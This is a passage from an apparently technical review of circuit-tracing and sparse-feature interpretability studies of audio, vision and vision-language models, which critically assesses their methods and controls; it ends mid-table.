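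That would also help in a plain competition, so back-patching's success is not evidence of suppression. In Qwen, the vectors at the audio positions became about 46% longer after the patch, and the answer position attended to them more. A useful control would lengthen the original early-layer vectors by the same amount without copying anything from later layers. If that worked equally well, the benefit came from a stronger signal from the recording rather than a more processed one.

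### Where the answer picks up the sound

Conflict prompts show which input determines the answer, but not when the decoder reads the recording. In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) studied this timing in five models from the DeSTA, Qwen and Voxtral families. They asked about the animal in a recording or about a speaker's emotion, gender or language, listing the options in the question. They then replaced the recording with silence of the same length and restored the original values at the text positions, one layer at a time.

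This avoids the timing problem in speech pairs, because the researchers patch only the written prompt, which is identical in both runs. As in the noise experiments on BLIP, the score is the share of the lost probability that patching restores. A high score means that, by the patched layer, the text positions have collected enough information from the recording to support the answer.

In the two Qwen models, the score stayed near zero through the early layers and rose sharply somewhere between layers 18 and 31. In the DeSTA models, it climbed gradually and levelled off after layer 15. Voxtral's score peaked earlier than the other models' for emotion and gender. These differences again make it risky to generalise from one model.

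When the researchers restored one text position at a time, the last one always had the strongest effect. This was almost inevitable because the model computes its answer from that position, and by the late layers its vector contains the answer. The weaker effects elsewhere are more informative. In the middle layers, restoring the words for the answer options also partly recovered the answer for some questions. In Qwen, for example, this happened with questions about animals. The model may use the options to select which information to take from the recording. Listing the options had a similar effect in Salazar and colleagues' tests with pictures.

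Chen, Huang and Lee describe silence as a neutral input with no information, but it is an odd recording to pair with a question about a speaker's gender because it contains no speaker. Silence also doesn't point to a different answer, so a patch can score well by restoring only the general information that someone is speaking. The researchers dropped every recording for which the model still gave the right answer when silence replaced the audio. If a model always answers "male" to silence, only recordings of women remain in the gender test.

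### Heads that attend to sound

The layer results do not show which heads fetch the information. Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, looked for these heads in Qwen2-Audio and R1-AQA, a model built on the same family and trained further to answer questions about sound. For each of the 1,024 heads in each model, they measured how much of the last position's attention went to the audio tokens, then correlated this with whether the model answered correctly. They kept the 20 heads with the strongest correlations.

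In Qwen2-Audio, these heads lay in nine layers between 14 and 26, roughly where the text positions start to pick up information from the sound. But the method doesn't show that the heads cause correct answers. Clear recordings might both attract more attention and be easier to answer questions about. Since the researchers ranked heads by the size of the correlation and ignored its sign, the 20 heads could include some that attend more to the sound when the model is wrong.

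The researchers then used the heads to steer the model. They ran each prompt once with the recording and once with silence, and added the difference to the model's final vector:

$$h^* = h_{\text{final}} + \beta \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \left(h_\ell^{\text{audio}} - h_\ell^{\text{silence}}\right)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at the last position after layer $\ell$, $\beta$ sets the strength, and $w_\ell$ is the share of the 20 heads that are in layer $\ell$. If five of the heads are in layer 22, $w_{22}$ is 0.25.

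On MMAU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds, steering raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 49.2% to 57.3% and R1-AQA's from 64.5% to 69.4%. The same procedure with 20 random heads added only about two points to each. This comparison shows that the layers containing the chosen heads are better places to steer than a random selection. Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya take it as evidence that the gains come from the heads they found, but it can't show that, because the formula uses the heads only to set the weights of the layers. Any other 20 heads spread over the same layers in the same numbers would produce the same intervention.

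A second test is more relevant because it used the outputs of the individual heads. Amplifying the 20 selected heads raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy to 54.3%, while amplifying random heads left it at 49.4%. Random heads from the same layers would be a stricter control. The researchers also didn't measure how well the model performs without the selected heads, or with only those heads. The 20 heads are good candidates for a circuit that reads sound, but nobody has yet shown that they form one.

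### Recalling a fact from a spoken prompt

A model given the spoken phrase "The capital of Italy is" has to recognise the words and then recall a fact it learned mostly from text. Modica and Landin tested whether Spirit LM recalls facts the same way from speech as from writing. They took 1,209 unfinished factual sentences and converted each to speech with a synthesiser. Spirit LM completed 73.9% of the written sentences correctly but only 11.0% of the spoken ones.

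The researchers then added noise to the tokens for the subject, such as "Italy", and restored the original values one layer and one token at a time. This is the denoising procedure used on BLIP, except that the noise covers only the subject. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applies the same procedure to Spirit LM. The table shows how much the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in Modica and Landin's experiments.

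| Model and input | Prompts | Drop in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---:|
| Llama 2, text | Completed correctly in writing | 51.0 |
| Spirit LM, text | Completed correctly in writing | 49.0 |
| Spirit LM, speech | Completed correctly in writing | 1.9 |
| Spirit LM, speech | Completed correctly in speech | 16.9 |

For written prompts, Spirit LM behaved almost exactly like Llama 2, the text model it came from. In both models, restoring middle-layer MLP values at the end of the subject had a clear effect, as did restoring attention values at the final token. Speech training apparently left this part of the text circuit largely unchanged, unlike the image training studied by Buzeta and colleagues.

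The spoken prompts produced a faint version of the same pattern around the end of the subject. Modica and Landin conclude that Spirit LM has no separate circuit for recalling facts from speech and that speech merely activates the text circuit less reliably. That is plausible, but the first speech result can't support it. Over the whole dataset, the model assigned the correct answer to a spoken prompt an average probability of 1.8%, so adding noise could hardly lower it. The second speech result is more useful, but it comes from only 70 prompts.

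The comparison also puts speech at a disadvantage. Written prompts averaged about 10 tokens, and spoken prompts averaged 63. Restoring one token can bring back most of a short written name, but a spoken name may cover a dozen tokens, and the other eleven remain noisy. The measured effect of the same circuit could therefore be much smaller for speech. Restoring all the tokens of a spoken word together would make the comparison fairer. The researchers mention the noise, errors in aligning words with tokens, and the limits of discrete speech tokens as possible reasons for the weak results.

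Other evidence suggests that speech at least reaches a text-like form inside such models. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) examines models trained, like Spirit LM, on sequences that alternate between speech and text. Simple classifiers applied to the internal values at speech tokens could recover the word being spoken, the next word and the answer to a factual prompt. The information is therefore present, but showing that the model uses it to recall the fact would require changing those values and observing the effect on the answer.

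### Loops and misheard words in speech recognisers

Speech recognisers have a simpler task, since they only have to transcribe speech. Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that reads the encoder's output through cross-attention as it writes the transcript. In *Beyond Transcription* (2025), Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues examined one of Whisper's known faults, repeating a phrase over and over.

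Researchers collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tend to cause repetition loops. In each decoder layer, they either set a component's output to zero or replaced it with the output from a recording that caused no loop. Changing cross-attention in layer 23 fixed 76% of the cases, and changing it in layer 18 fixed another 13%. Changing a single head in layer 18, one of 640 cross-attention heads, reduced repetition by 78.1%. Changing self-attention or MLP blocks had no measurable effect.

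If stopping either layer 18 or layer 23 ends most of the loops, the loops probably depend on both layers. The result is unusually localised for a finding about sound, but it identifies layers that sustain a fault, and a transcript without repetitions can still be wrong. The experiment provides little evidence about which components turn sound into words when Whisper works properly.

The same researchers also ran the white-noise experiment on misheard words that Cirillo and colleagues describe. They synthesised 700 sentences in which an unlikely word resembled a more likely one, such as "white lice" in a context that suggested "white rice". Whisper wrote the more likely word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. They then blended the values of individual components with values from a recording of white noise.

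Changes to Whisper's encoder restored the spoken word in 130 cases, and changes to its decoder did so in 126. In Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 171 and 147. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues conclude that the encoder already favours words that fit the context. Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper's encoder, so if they are right, a circuit map that starts at Qwen2-Audio's decoder would miss part of the cause of these errors.

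However, the researchers appear to count a case as restored if any one of their interventions worked. With dozens of components to disturb, some interventions could correct an uncertain word by chance. Disturbing the same components on correctly transcribed sentences would show how often noise makes a correct word wrong. If that were rare, the evidence for a bias in the encoder would be much stronger.

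In another experiment, they skipped the encoder's upper layers and passed earlier values straight to the decoder. For 390 of 400 recordings in three languages, Qwen2-Audio at some point produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door". The researchers suggest that the sentence comes from a dataset of acted emotional speech in the model's training data. An intervention that creates abnormal internal values can therefore produce a fluent, memorised sentence unrelated to the recording.

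### Sound and video together

Models that also take video can ignore a recording in another way, by answering from the picture. Much of the evidence is behavioural. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) uses test items that pair a sound with an image suggesting a different answer. On 67 of 260 items, the original model followed the image, while both a repaired version and one trained further with reinforcement learning followed the sound.

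In one of that study's failures, a question came with an image and a recording of an ensemble. The two improved models described the recording's violin melody but still answered from the image. They had evidently extracted some information from the audio, so a failure to process it can't fully explain the error. The written output doesn't show where in the model the image overrode the audio.

Attention knockouts, which block one group of positions from attending to another, get closer to the mechanism. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that the deeper layers favour visual information, and that blocking the visual signal there restores the models' ability to reason about sound. The paper describes this as active suppression of audio but, as with text and speech, blocking the stronger source would also help the weaker one if the two simply competed.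 The result shows that usable information about the sound was still available at that depth.

*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) uses knockouts to trace how sound and images flow towards the answer, both in videos with sound and in prompts that contain several separate inputs. It also mentions concurrent work that uses causal tracing to find where tokens store information that crosses between sound and vision. Knockouts identify routes and layers, but mapping a circuit also requires showing which heads and neurons along those routes are enough to produce the answer. None of these results shows this for sound and video together.

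### Music, tone of voice and other sounds

Of the audio studies described here, only the one by Cho and colleagues isolates sets of heads and neurons and tests whether they are enough to perform a task. All four of its tasks depend on the words in a recording, not on emotion, prosody or the speaker's identity.

The encoders contain some of this information. A simple classifier trained on Whisper's encoder identified a speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy, while Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same encoder, reached 87.8% when Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues asked it directly. A similar classifier distinguished four English accents with 97% accuracy. The decoder may therefore leave some of the information unused, but the gap in gender accuracy doesn't show where this happens. Chen, Huang and Lee traced emotion and gender through the model, but only at the level of whole layers and positions.

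The evidence for sounds without speech is similarly coarse. It includes the same layer tracing for animal sounds and patching whole MLP blocks with the sound of a vacuum cleaner. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) steers features in Whisper's encoder to reduce hallucinated text for recordings without speech. For music, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya used steering to raise accuracy by 5.1 points in Qwen2-Audio and 3.9 in R1-AQA. Those gains show that the models can make more use of a musical recording, but not which components recognise an instrument or a chord.

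Music could be a good place to start, because its comparison recordings may be easier to build than those for speech. A synthesiser can play a C major chord, then play it again with the E lowered to E flat, which makes it C minor. The notes have the same timing in both versions, but the correct answer changes from "major" to "minor".

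## Tracing individual features from image to answer

A circuit of heads and neurons shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what information each part carries. Neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. If one neuron is part of the patterns for both dogs and door handles, finding it in a circuit reveals little about what the model recognised.

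Researchers therefore try to recover the patterns themselves, called features, and trace how each one affects later ones. Yang and colleagues did this for Gemma-3-4B, using what they describe as the first framework for circuit tracing in vision-language models.

### Replacing neurons with features

A sparse autoencoder takes the vector at some point in the network, expands it into a much longer list of feature activations, sets almost all of them to zero, and rebuilds the original vector from the rest. A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP block and tries to reproduce the block's output. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained both kinds on Gemma-3-4B and define them with the same two equations:

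$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of feature activations, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constants. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_e$), which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_d$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training pushes $\hat{y}$ towards $x$ in a sparse autoencoder and towards $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ in a transcoder.

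Sparse autoencoder features describe what is present at one point in the model. To connect them to features in the next layer, a researcher still has to trace their effects through the MLP block's neurons, which combine their inputs nonlinearly. Transcoder features replace those neurons. They read from the block's input and write to its output, so a researcher can calculate the link between an earlier and a later feature directly from their vectors.

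Yang and colleagues trained 34 transcoders, one per MLP block in the decoder, on 144,000 text passages and 216,000 images with captions or questions. Each transcoder has 163,840 features, 64 times the width of the residual stream, but only the 48 largest stay active at any token.

A transcoder never reproduces its block exactly. Researchers measure the shortfall as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a copy no better than always predicting the average output. The transcoders that Damianos and colleagues trained, with 64 active features per token, averaged 0.049. Yang and colleagues add the missing part to the graph as an error node,

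$$e(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x),$$

where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. The error node keeps the graph from crediting features with work they didn't do. But it has no label, so whatever passes through it remains unexplained.

In every layer, transcoders trained on text and images explained more of the variance than transcoders trained on text alone, with the largest gap in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues connect this larger gap with visual information joining the model's other representations there. However, they scored each set of transcoders on the kind of data it was trained on, and image tokens may be easier to reconstruct because neighbouring ones often resemble each other.

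### Building the attribution graph

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the text and image embeddings, the active features at each layer and position, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. Each edge gives one node's contribution to another.

Contributions only add up neatly in a linear system, which a transformer is not. The researchers therefore run the prompt once and then hold the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the on-off states of the features at the values from that run. What remains is linear, and the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

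$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \big(f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(s)}\big)^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, f_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}.$$

The source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$. Its decoder vector $f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(s)}$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and the encoder vector $f_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}$ is the direction that activates the target feature $t$. The matrix $J_{s \to t}$ describes how a change at the source's layer and position reaches the target through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream.

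Suppose a feature for round objects has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a later feature for planets, so it contributes 2 to the planet feature's input. If an image embedding adds 1.5, an error node adds 1 and everything else adds 0.5, the total input is 5. The graph then accounts for all of the planet feature's input, although a fifth of it comes from the unlabelled error node.

Freezing attention is a particularly serious limitation for questions about pictures. Suppose a head at the last position gives 30% of its attention to the image token covering a dog. The graph shows what information the head moved from that token, but not why it attended there. If the word "dog" in the question directed the head to the animal, the graph omits that influence. The limitation comes from the method and also applies to text. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software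 library for building such graphs of text models, also freezes attention and describes attributing it as an important next step.

With 48 active features per token in each of 34 layers, one picture adds 417,792 active features, compared with 16,320 for ten text tokens. Yang and colleagues consider at most the 7,500 most influential features. They then add nodes until these account for 80% of the total influence on the answer, and edges until they account for 98%. The graph usually has fewer than 2,000 features, less than half a per cent of those active.

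That is still too many features to read as an explanation. People therefore inspect the features, group those that seem to have the same function and add up the contributions between groups. For the picture of a sea otter, this gives a diagram with a few labelled boxes. The diagram depends on the labels, which are much harder to assign to features on image tokens.

### Labelling features on image tokens

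To label a text feature, an analyst collects the passages that activate it most strongly and reads the tokens where it is active in context. If the feature is active on "Rome", "Paris" and "Cairo", it probably relates to capitals or large cities. A passage of a few hundred tokens can provide hundreds of such examples.

An image token has no word attached, and it may carry information from anywhere in the picture because both the encoder and the decoder mix information between image tokens. If a feature is active at the token over an otter's ear, an analyst can't tell whether the feature responds to the ear, the whole animal or the water.

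Yang and colleagues try to recover the source with attention rollout, which follows attention back through the vision encoder's last layers. In each layer, they select the heads with the most concentrated attention and average their attention matrices. They then add an identity matrix to represent the information that stays at each token, and rescale every row so that it sums to 1. Multiplying these matrices across the layers estimates how much each final token draws on every position:

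$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L-K+1)}\,\tilde{A}^{(L-K+2)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(L)}$$

where $L$ is the number of encoder layers, $K$ is the number included and $\tilde{A}^{(\ell)}$ is the rescaled matrix for layer $\ell$. For example, suppose two tokens each give 80% of their attention to themselves and 20% to the other. After the identity matrix and the rescaling, the shares are 90% and 10%. Over two such layers, they become 82% and 18%. The researchers turn each token's row into a heat map and lay it over the picture.

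The paper reports that the maps sometimes fail to pick out the relevant region or provide useful context. The way they are calculated gives several reasons to expect this. Attention weights show which positions a head attends to, but not how much the information it copies matters, and rollout ignores what the encoder's MLP blocks do. Using only the most focused heads in the last layers also tends to make the mixing look more local than it was. And the maps stop at the encoder, so they can't show what information image tokens exchanged in the decoder before a feature in, say, layer 20 became active.

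The features in the otter graph became much easier to label after the researchers added 30 photographs of sea otters to the examples. However, these photographs could also lead to a wrong label, because a feature for wet fur would be active on all 30 too. Testing a feature on pictures of seals and wet dogs would show whether "sea otter" is the right label.

### What labelling costs

Yang and colleagues trained 5.6 million features in about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours. Damianos and colleagues trained 1.4 million features on the same model in about 7 hours per layer on one A100, or 238 GPU-hours for all 34 layers. For text alone, Draye and colleagues trained about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The comparison is loose because the three projects used different designs and the text model is much smaller, but there is no sign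 in these figures that images dramatically increase the GPU time needed per feature.

Yang and colleagues need 20 minutes on a single H100 to compute one attribution graph for a simple question about an image. Finding the examples that activate the graph's roughly 1,000 features takes another 20 GPU-hours. Looking at those examples and labeling the features would then take one person about 33 hours, at two minutes per feature.

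Part of the reason is that each picture contributes little. Yang and colleagues estimate that, in unfavourable cases, all 256 tokens of an image may be no more useful for labelling than one text token. Their labelling set has 28,000 images, or about 7.2 million image tokens. If every image were such a case, those tokens would be as useful as about 14 of the set's 10,000 text passages, which are 2,048 tokens each. The encoder also adds computation.

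Storage is less of an obstacle. The heat maps for all 28,000 images occupy about 2 TB and take around two hours to compute on one H100. Text models need no such maps, but training on text can require more storage in total. Draye and colleagues report that the saved activations for their Llama model took up about 4 TB after compression and would have taken up about 20 TB without it.

Tools for text models usually calculate all feature activations in advance, so an analyst can look up any feature in any graph. Yang and colleagues calculate activations only for the features in the graph they are studying. This saves time on a single graph but leaves most of the 5.6 million features unlabelled, and a researcher who traces a new picture may have to start again.

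### When visual and verbal information meet

In the graphs that Yang and colleagues examined, features that combine a concept's appearance with its meaning appear only from around layer 20 of 34. For a picture of Mars, visual features such as a general planet detector lead to more specific ones and finally to a feature that responds both to the planet's appearance and to the word "Mars". This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding, made with a different method and larger models, that image tokens become more similar to text in later layers.

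The boundary at layer 20 is tentative because it comes from reading features in selected graphs, not from counting how many features in each layer combine the two kinds of information. Early layers also have a high share of features that are almost never active, and Yang and colleagues say they lack a good method for identifying low-level patterns there, so some joint features may have gone unrecognised. In their addition example, image embeddings activate features for numerals in the lower layers, including one for numbers from 0 to 5, which suggests that the two kinds of information may combine earlier for simple concepts.

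The graph for the sea otter shows how mixed these features can be. One responds to sea lions, presumably because they look similar. Another responds to pictures of sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers, which look little like an otter but also have "sea" in their names. A third is associated with the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live. The sea lion feature supports Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the decoder keeps a distinct visual space deep into the network. However, the "sea" feature suggests that language has shaped at least part of what the image activates.

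### Adding numbers in a picture

When the model is given an image of "1 + 2", its intermediate layers contain visual features for the numeral 3, which isn't in the image. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does part of the calculation in visual form. However, in their appendix they describe a group of features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers, and suggest that these perform the addition in semantic form.

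The graph can't easily show whether a feature for 3 helps produce the answer or only represents an answer that other features have already computed. The researchers acknowledge that they have trouble telling these apart. One test would be suppressing the visual feature for 3 to see whether the model can still add 1 and 2. A stronger test would use many sums with the same answer, such as 1 + 2 and 0 + 3, because a feature that responds to the appearance of one equation might not be active for the other.

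### The hand with six fingers

Given a picture of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", the model answers 5. The logit for 6 is no higher than those for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The graph shows a direct route from the image embeddings to the answer through features that link the appearance of a hand with the number five. The model seems to recognise a hand and give the usual number of fingers instead of counting them.

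Yang and colleagues give two accounts of the missing evidence that don't quite agree. In the main text, they write that hand features overpower the visual features for six, but in the appendix they report that they could find no feature for six in the graph. They did find features for groups of three objects in the addition example, so they suspect that the encoder failed to represent the sixth finger clearly, though they allow that the decoder may have ignored it.

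The way the graph is built offers another explanation. It includes only enough candidate answers to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. If the model assigned nearly all the probability to 5, the graph would have no node for 6, and pruning would probably remove any features that weakly supported it. A feature can therefore be missing from the graph but present in the model. Researchers could edit one finger out of the picture and train a simple classifier to distinguish the encoder's outputs for the two versions. If the classifier succeeded on new hands, the encoder had represented the extra finger and the error arose later.

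### Turning Mars into Earth

The clearest intervention uses the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars or Earth. Yang and colleagues traced a graph for each picture. They then ran the model on Mars, suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and activated the ones they had found for Earth. Later features and the final answer changed to Earth-related ones. To set a feature to a new value, they change the residual stream $h$ by

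$$h \leftarrow h + (v - z)\, d,$$

where $z$ is the feature's current activation, $v$ is the new one and $d$ is its decoder vector. If a Mars feature has an activation of 6, setting it to 0 subtracts six times its decoder vector.

This shows that the chosen features can steer the answer. It is weaker evidence that the graph describes how the model normally identifies a planet, because the prompt already calls for a planet's name and the researchers selected features that push towards "Earth". A useful control would activate the same Earth features while the model processes a picture of a cat. If the answer were still "Earth", the features could be producing the word without the rest of the circuit.

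The intervention also takes place in the replacement model, where transcoders replace the MLP blocks. Small errors in one layer become part of the input to the next, so the replacement model may respond differently from Gemma. The researchers could check for this by adding the same vectors to the residual stream of the original model.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model, relied on people to draw the circuits, and didn't evaluate the circuits quantitatively because of the manual work involved. Feature circuits can be evaluated quantitatively. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measures the faithfulness and completeness of its circuits in three image encoders, using 1,500 randomly chosen pictures. But it covers only encoders, which don't require a researcher to trace the image through a question to a written answer.

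### A second look at Gemma

Damianos and colleagues extended the work on Gemma with more systematic tests of whether transcoders are better than sparse autoencoders at finding the image patches that influence a word in a caption. For each patch, they multiplied every feature's activation by the effect of its decoder vector on the word's logit, then combined the results across features and layers. In their examples, removing the ten patches ranked highest using transcoders lowered the word's probability more than removing the top ten found using sparse autoencoders.

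The researchers attribute the difference to transcoders capturing what a layer does instead of what it contains. This is hard to establish from the score, because adding up the scores of all the features gives roughly the score of the MLP output. For example, suppose two features write (3, 0) and (1, 2) into the output, and the logit rises by 1 for each unit in either direction. Each feature scores 3, and their combined output, (4, 2), scores 6. Both methods reconstruct the same outputs, with 4.9% and 4.8% of the variance unexplained, so their patch scores should be nearly equal. If the researchers added the contributions as their formula does, the differences must come from reconstruction errors and constant terms.

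Another test paired pictures with questions that don't need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the top-ranked patches had almost no effect, and the graphs showed hardly any connection between the image and the answer. The patch result would be expected however the method ranked the patches, because the model can answer without the picture. The graph result is more useful because it suggests that the method doesn't add false visual pathways when the question doesn't need the image.

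Damianos and colleagues also tried to predict hallucinations from the shape of the graphs. They used 150 of Gemma's answers, 100 of which GPT-5 had labeled as hallucinated and 50 as correct. In the hallucinated cases, the paths covered a slightly shorter distance between tokens (64.5 positions on average, compared with 69.6) and depended a little more on a few strong features. A classifier based on five such measures reached an AUC of 0.68, which means it would rank a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one 68% of the time.

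The researchers call this signal modest and the results preliminary. Their random baseline scored 0.55 rather than the expected 0.50, so the real advantage may be smaller than it looks. They compared the classifier only with random guessing and with always predicting a hallucination. A simple measure such as answer length might perform as well, particularly since the distance between tokens could depend on it.

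Other researchers have applied the approach to image generators. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds transcoders and feature graphs for FLUX.1, which starts from noise and refines it in steps. The transcoders take the current step into account, and the graphs, like those for Gemma, hold attention fixed for each prompt.

### Near-duplicate features

Yang and colleagues often found many almost identical visual features active in the same graph. This may happen because a concept persists through several layers. If the residual stream represents "planet" from layer 8 to layer 14, seven transcoders may each learn their own planet feature. An analyst then has to label and group seven nodes for one concept.

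A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature write to later layers as well as its own. The reconstructed MLP output of layer $j$ becomes

$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\, W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{i \to j},$$

where $z_i$ holds the feature activations in layer $i$, and each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{i \to j}$. A single planet feature in layer 8 could then supply its contribution to all seven layers. Draye and colleagues say this makes graphs of text models much more compact. The price is a large number of extra decoder matrices. For Gemma's 34 layers, there would be 595 instead of 34.

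Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, applied cross-layer transcoders to CLIP's image encoder. The transcoders typically explained 89% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders preserved CLIP's accuracy best in the later layers, or when the researchers replaced the outputs only at the class token.

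They also measured how much each layer's features contributed to later layers. The class token drew on features from many layers, but at the image patches, most of the contribution to a layer came from that layer's own features. If image tokens in a language model's decoder behave the same way, cross-layer transcoders may remove fewer duplicates there than they do for text. These transcoders also wouldn't remove duplicates within one layer, or repeated activations of the same feature at 20 neighbouring tokens. Nobody appears to have published a cross-layer transcoder for a full vision-language model, so it's unclear how much one would help.

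### Sorting CLIP's features by modality

Deciding whether a feature is visual, verbal or both doesn't have to depend on a person's reading of examples. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, propose a Modality Dominance Score for features in CLIP, which has one encoder for pictures and another for captions. They pass $m$ matching pairs through the encoders and calculate

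$$R(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{(Z_I)_{ik}}{(Z_I)_{ik} + (Z_T)_{ik}},$$

where $(Z_I)_{ik}$ is the activation of feature $k$ on picture $i$ and $(Z_T)_{ik}$ is its activation on the caption. A feature with an activation of 3 on a picture and 1 on its caption scores 0.75 for that pair. Features more than one standard deviation above the average score count as image-dominant, those more than one below as text-dominant, and the rest as cross-modal.

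One image-dominant feature responded to repeating patterns of various shapes and colours, which are hard to describe in words. A text-dominant feature responded to captions with strong emotion, and the pictures that activated it had little in common. Cross-modal features, the largest group, included one for people doing activities and one for outdoor scenery.

Yan and colleagues tested the categories by removing features from CLIP's representations of men and women. For pictures, removing image-dominant features lowered the probability of the original gender label from 0.834 to 0.785, compared with 0.828 for text-dominant features and 0.815 for random ones. For captions, removing text-dominant features lowered the probability from 0.709 to 0.639, and removing image-dominant ones had no effect. The effects are small but in the expected direction.

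However, the categories are relative to the distribution of scores. If the average score is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.10, a feature with a score of 0.56 counts as image-dominant even though it is almost as active on captions. Some features will also fall outside the middle range in nearly any model, even one that doesn't separate the modalities. Fixed limits, such as 0.25 and 0.75, would make models easier to compare.

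A similar score could test the claim about layer 20 in Gemma. Researchers could measure each transcoder feature's activation on pictures and on matching descriptions, then count the cross-modal features in each layer. The count wouldn't require labels, so it could include the early features that are hard to name.

### Sparse features in audio models

An audio feature can be easier to examine than a visual one because an analyst can listen to the moments when it is active. But each token covers only a fraction of a second, often too little to recognise a sound. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, therefore label whole clips. They trained sparse autoencoders on three layers of Qwen2-Audio's decoder and ranked the clips for each feature by

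$$r = \mu \cdot c,$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's average activation over the clip and $c$ is the share of tokens at which it is active. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 at 10 of the 100 tokens in one clip, and an activation of 1 at 80 of the 100 tokens in another. Its average is 0.8 in both, but the scores are 0.08 and 0.64. The ranking favours sounds that last, such as rain. The best example of a door slamming could rank low because most of the clip is silent.

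For each feature, an audio language model describes the four highest-ranked clips, and a text model summarises what the descriptions have in common. This removes most of the manual work that limits the graphs of Gemma. Expert listeners rated the labels for 50 randomly selected concepts 4.29 out of 5 on average. When Faisal and colleagues applied the same procedure to the model's original activations, the labels averaged 2.13. The concepts came from features selected for having similar-sounding top clips, so the average feature may be harder to label. Because the descriptions cover everything in a clip, a label could also name a sound that only accompanies the one the feature responds to.

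When Faisal and colleagues strengthened features associated with happiness, the model changed its answer to "happy" for 75% of neutral recordings and 68% of sad ones. When they used the original activations instead of features, the same procedure changed the answer for 13% of neutral recordings and 8% of sad ones. This provides some of the missing evidence about tone of voice in audio language models, but it doesn't show how the features connect to each other or to the answer.

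*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of the speech models Whisper and HuBERT and found features for laughter, whispering and background noises. Steering some of the features reduced Whisper's false detections of speech by 70%. But erasing a concept required removing 19% to 27% of the features, so a single feature labelled "laughter" may capture only a small part of how the encoder represents laughter. Just over half of the features reappeared when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start.

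Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues examined seven audio encoders in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* and found that accurate transcoders don't necessarily have readable features. Their transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance in the next layer's values, but this accuracy correlated only weakly (0.123) with how consistently the features responded to a single class of sound. In one version of Whisper, they found no class-specific connections between layers. The low reconstruction error of Gemma's transcoders is therefore poor evidence that people can label the features correctly.

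Separating a speaker's words from their voice is also difficult. *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings* (Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani, 2025) extracts interpretable features from vectors that represent a speaker's voice and depend little on the words spoken. For speech encoders, *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains one group of features to recognise speech sounds and another to identify the speaker, emotion and prosody. If the separation holds, researchers could change the features for anger without changing those for the words, and would not need to make matched recordings of an angry and a calm speaker.

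## What the results allow researchers to claim

A circuit study can support four different claims: that a component matters, that a circuit is sufficient for a task, that the circuit is necessary, or that researchers understand the mechanism. Researchers can easily mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for another. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024) describes an example from a vision transformer given a picture of a cat and a dog. Patching one attention head at the class token switched the model's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie".

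The head can evidently determine the answer for that picture. But the patch doesn't show whether the head does the same for other pictures, which components supply its information, or whether the model could still answer without it. Joseph lists the first of these questions, and finding the full cat-and-dog circuit, among the field's open problems.

### Four claims and their tests

Each claim needs its own test.

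| Claim | Test | Example from vision or audio |
|---|---|---|
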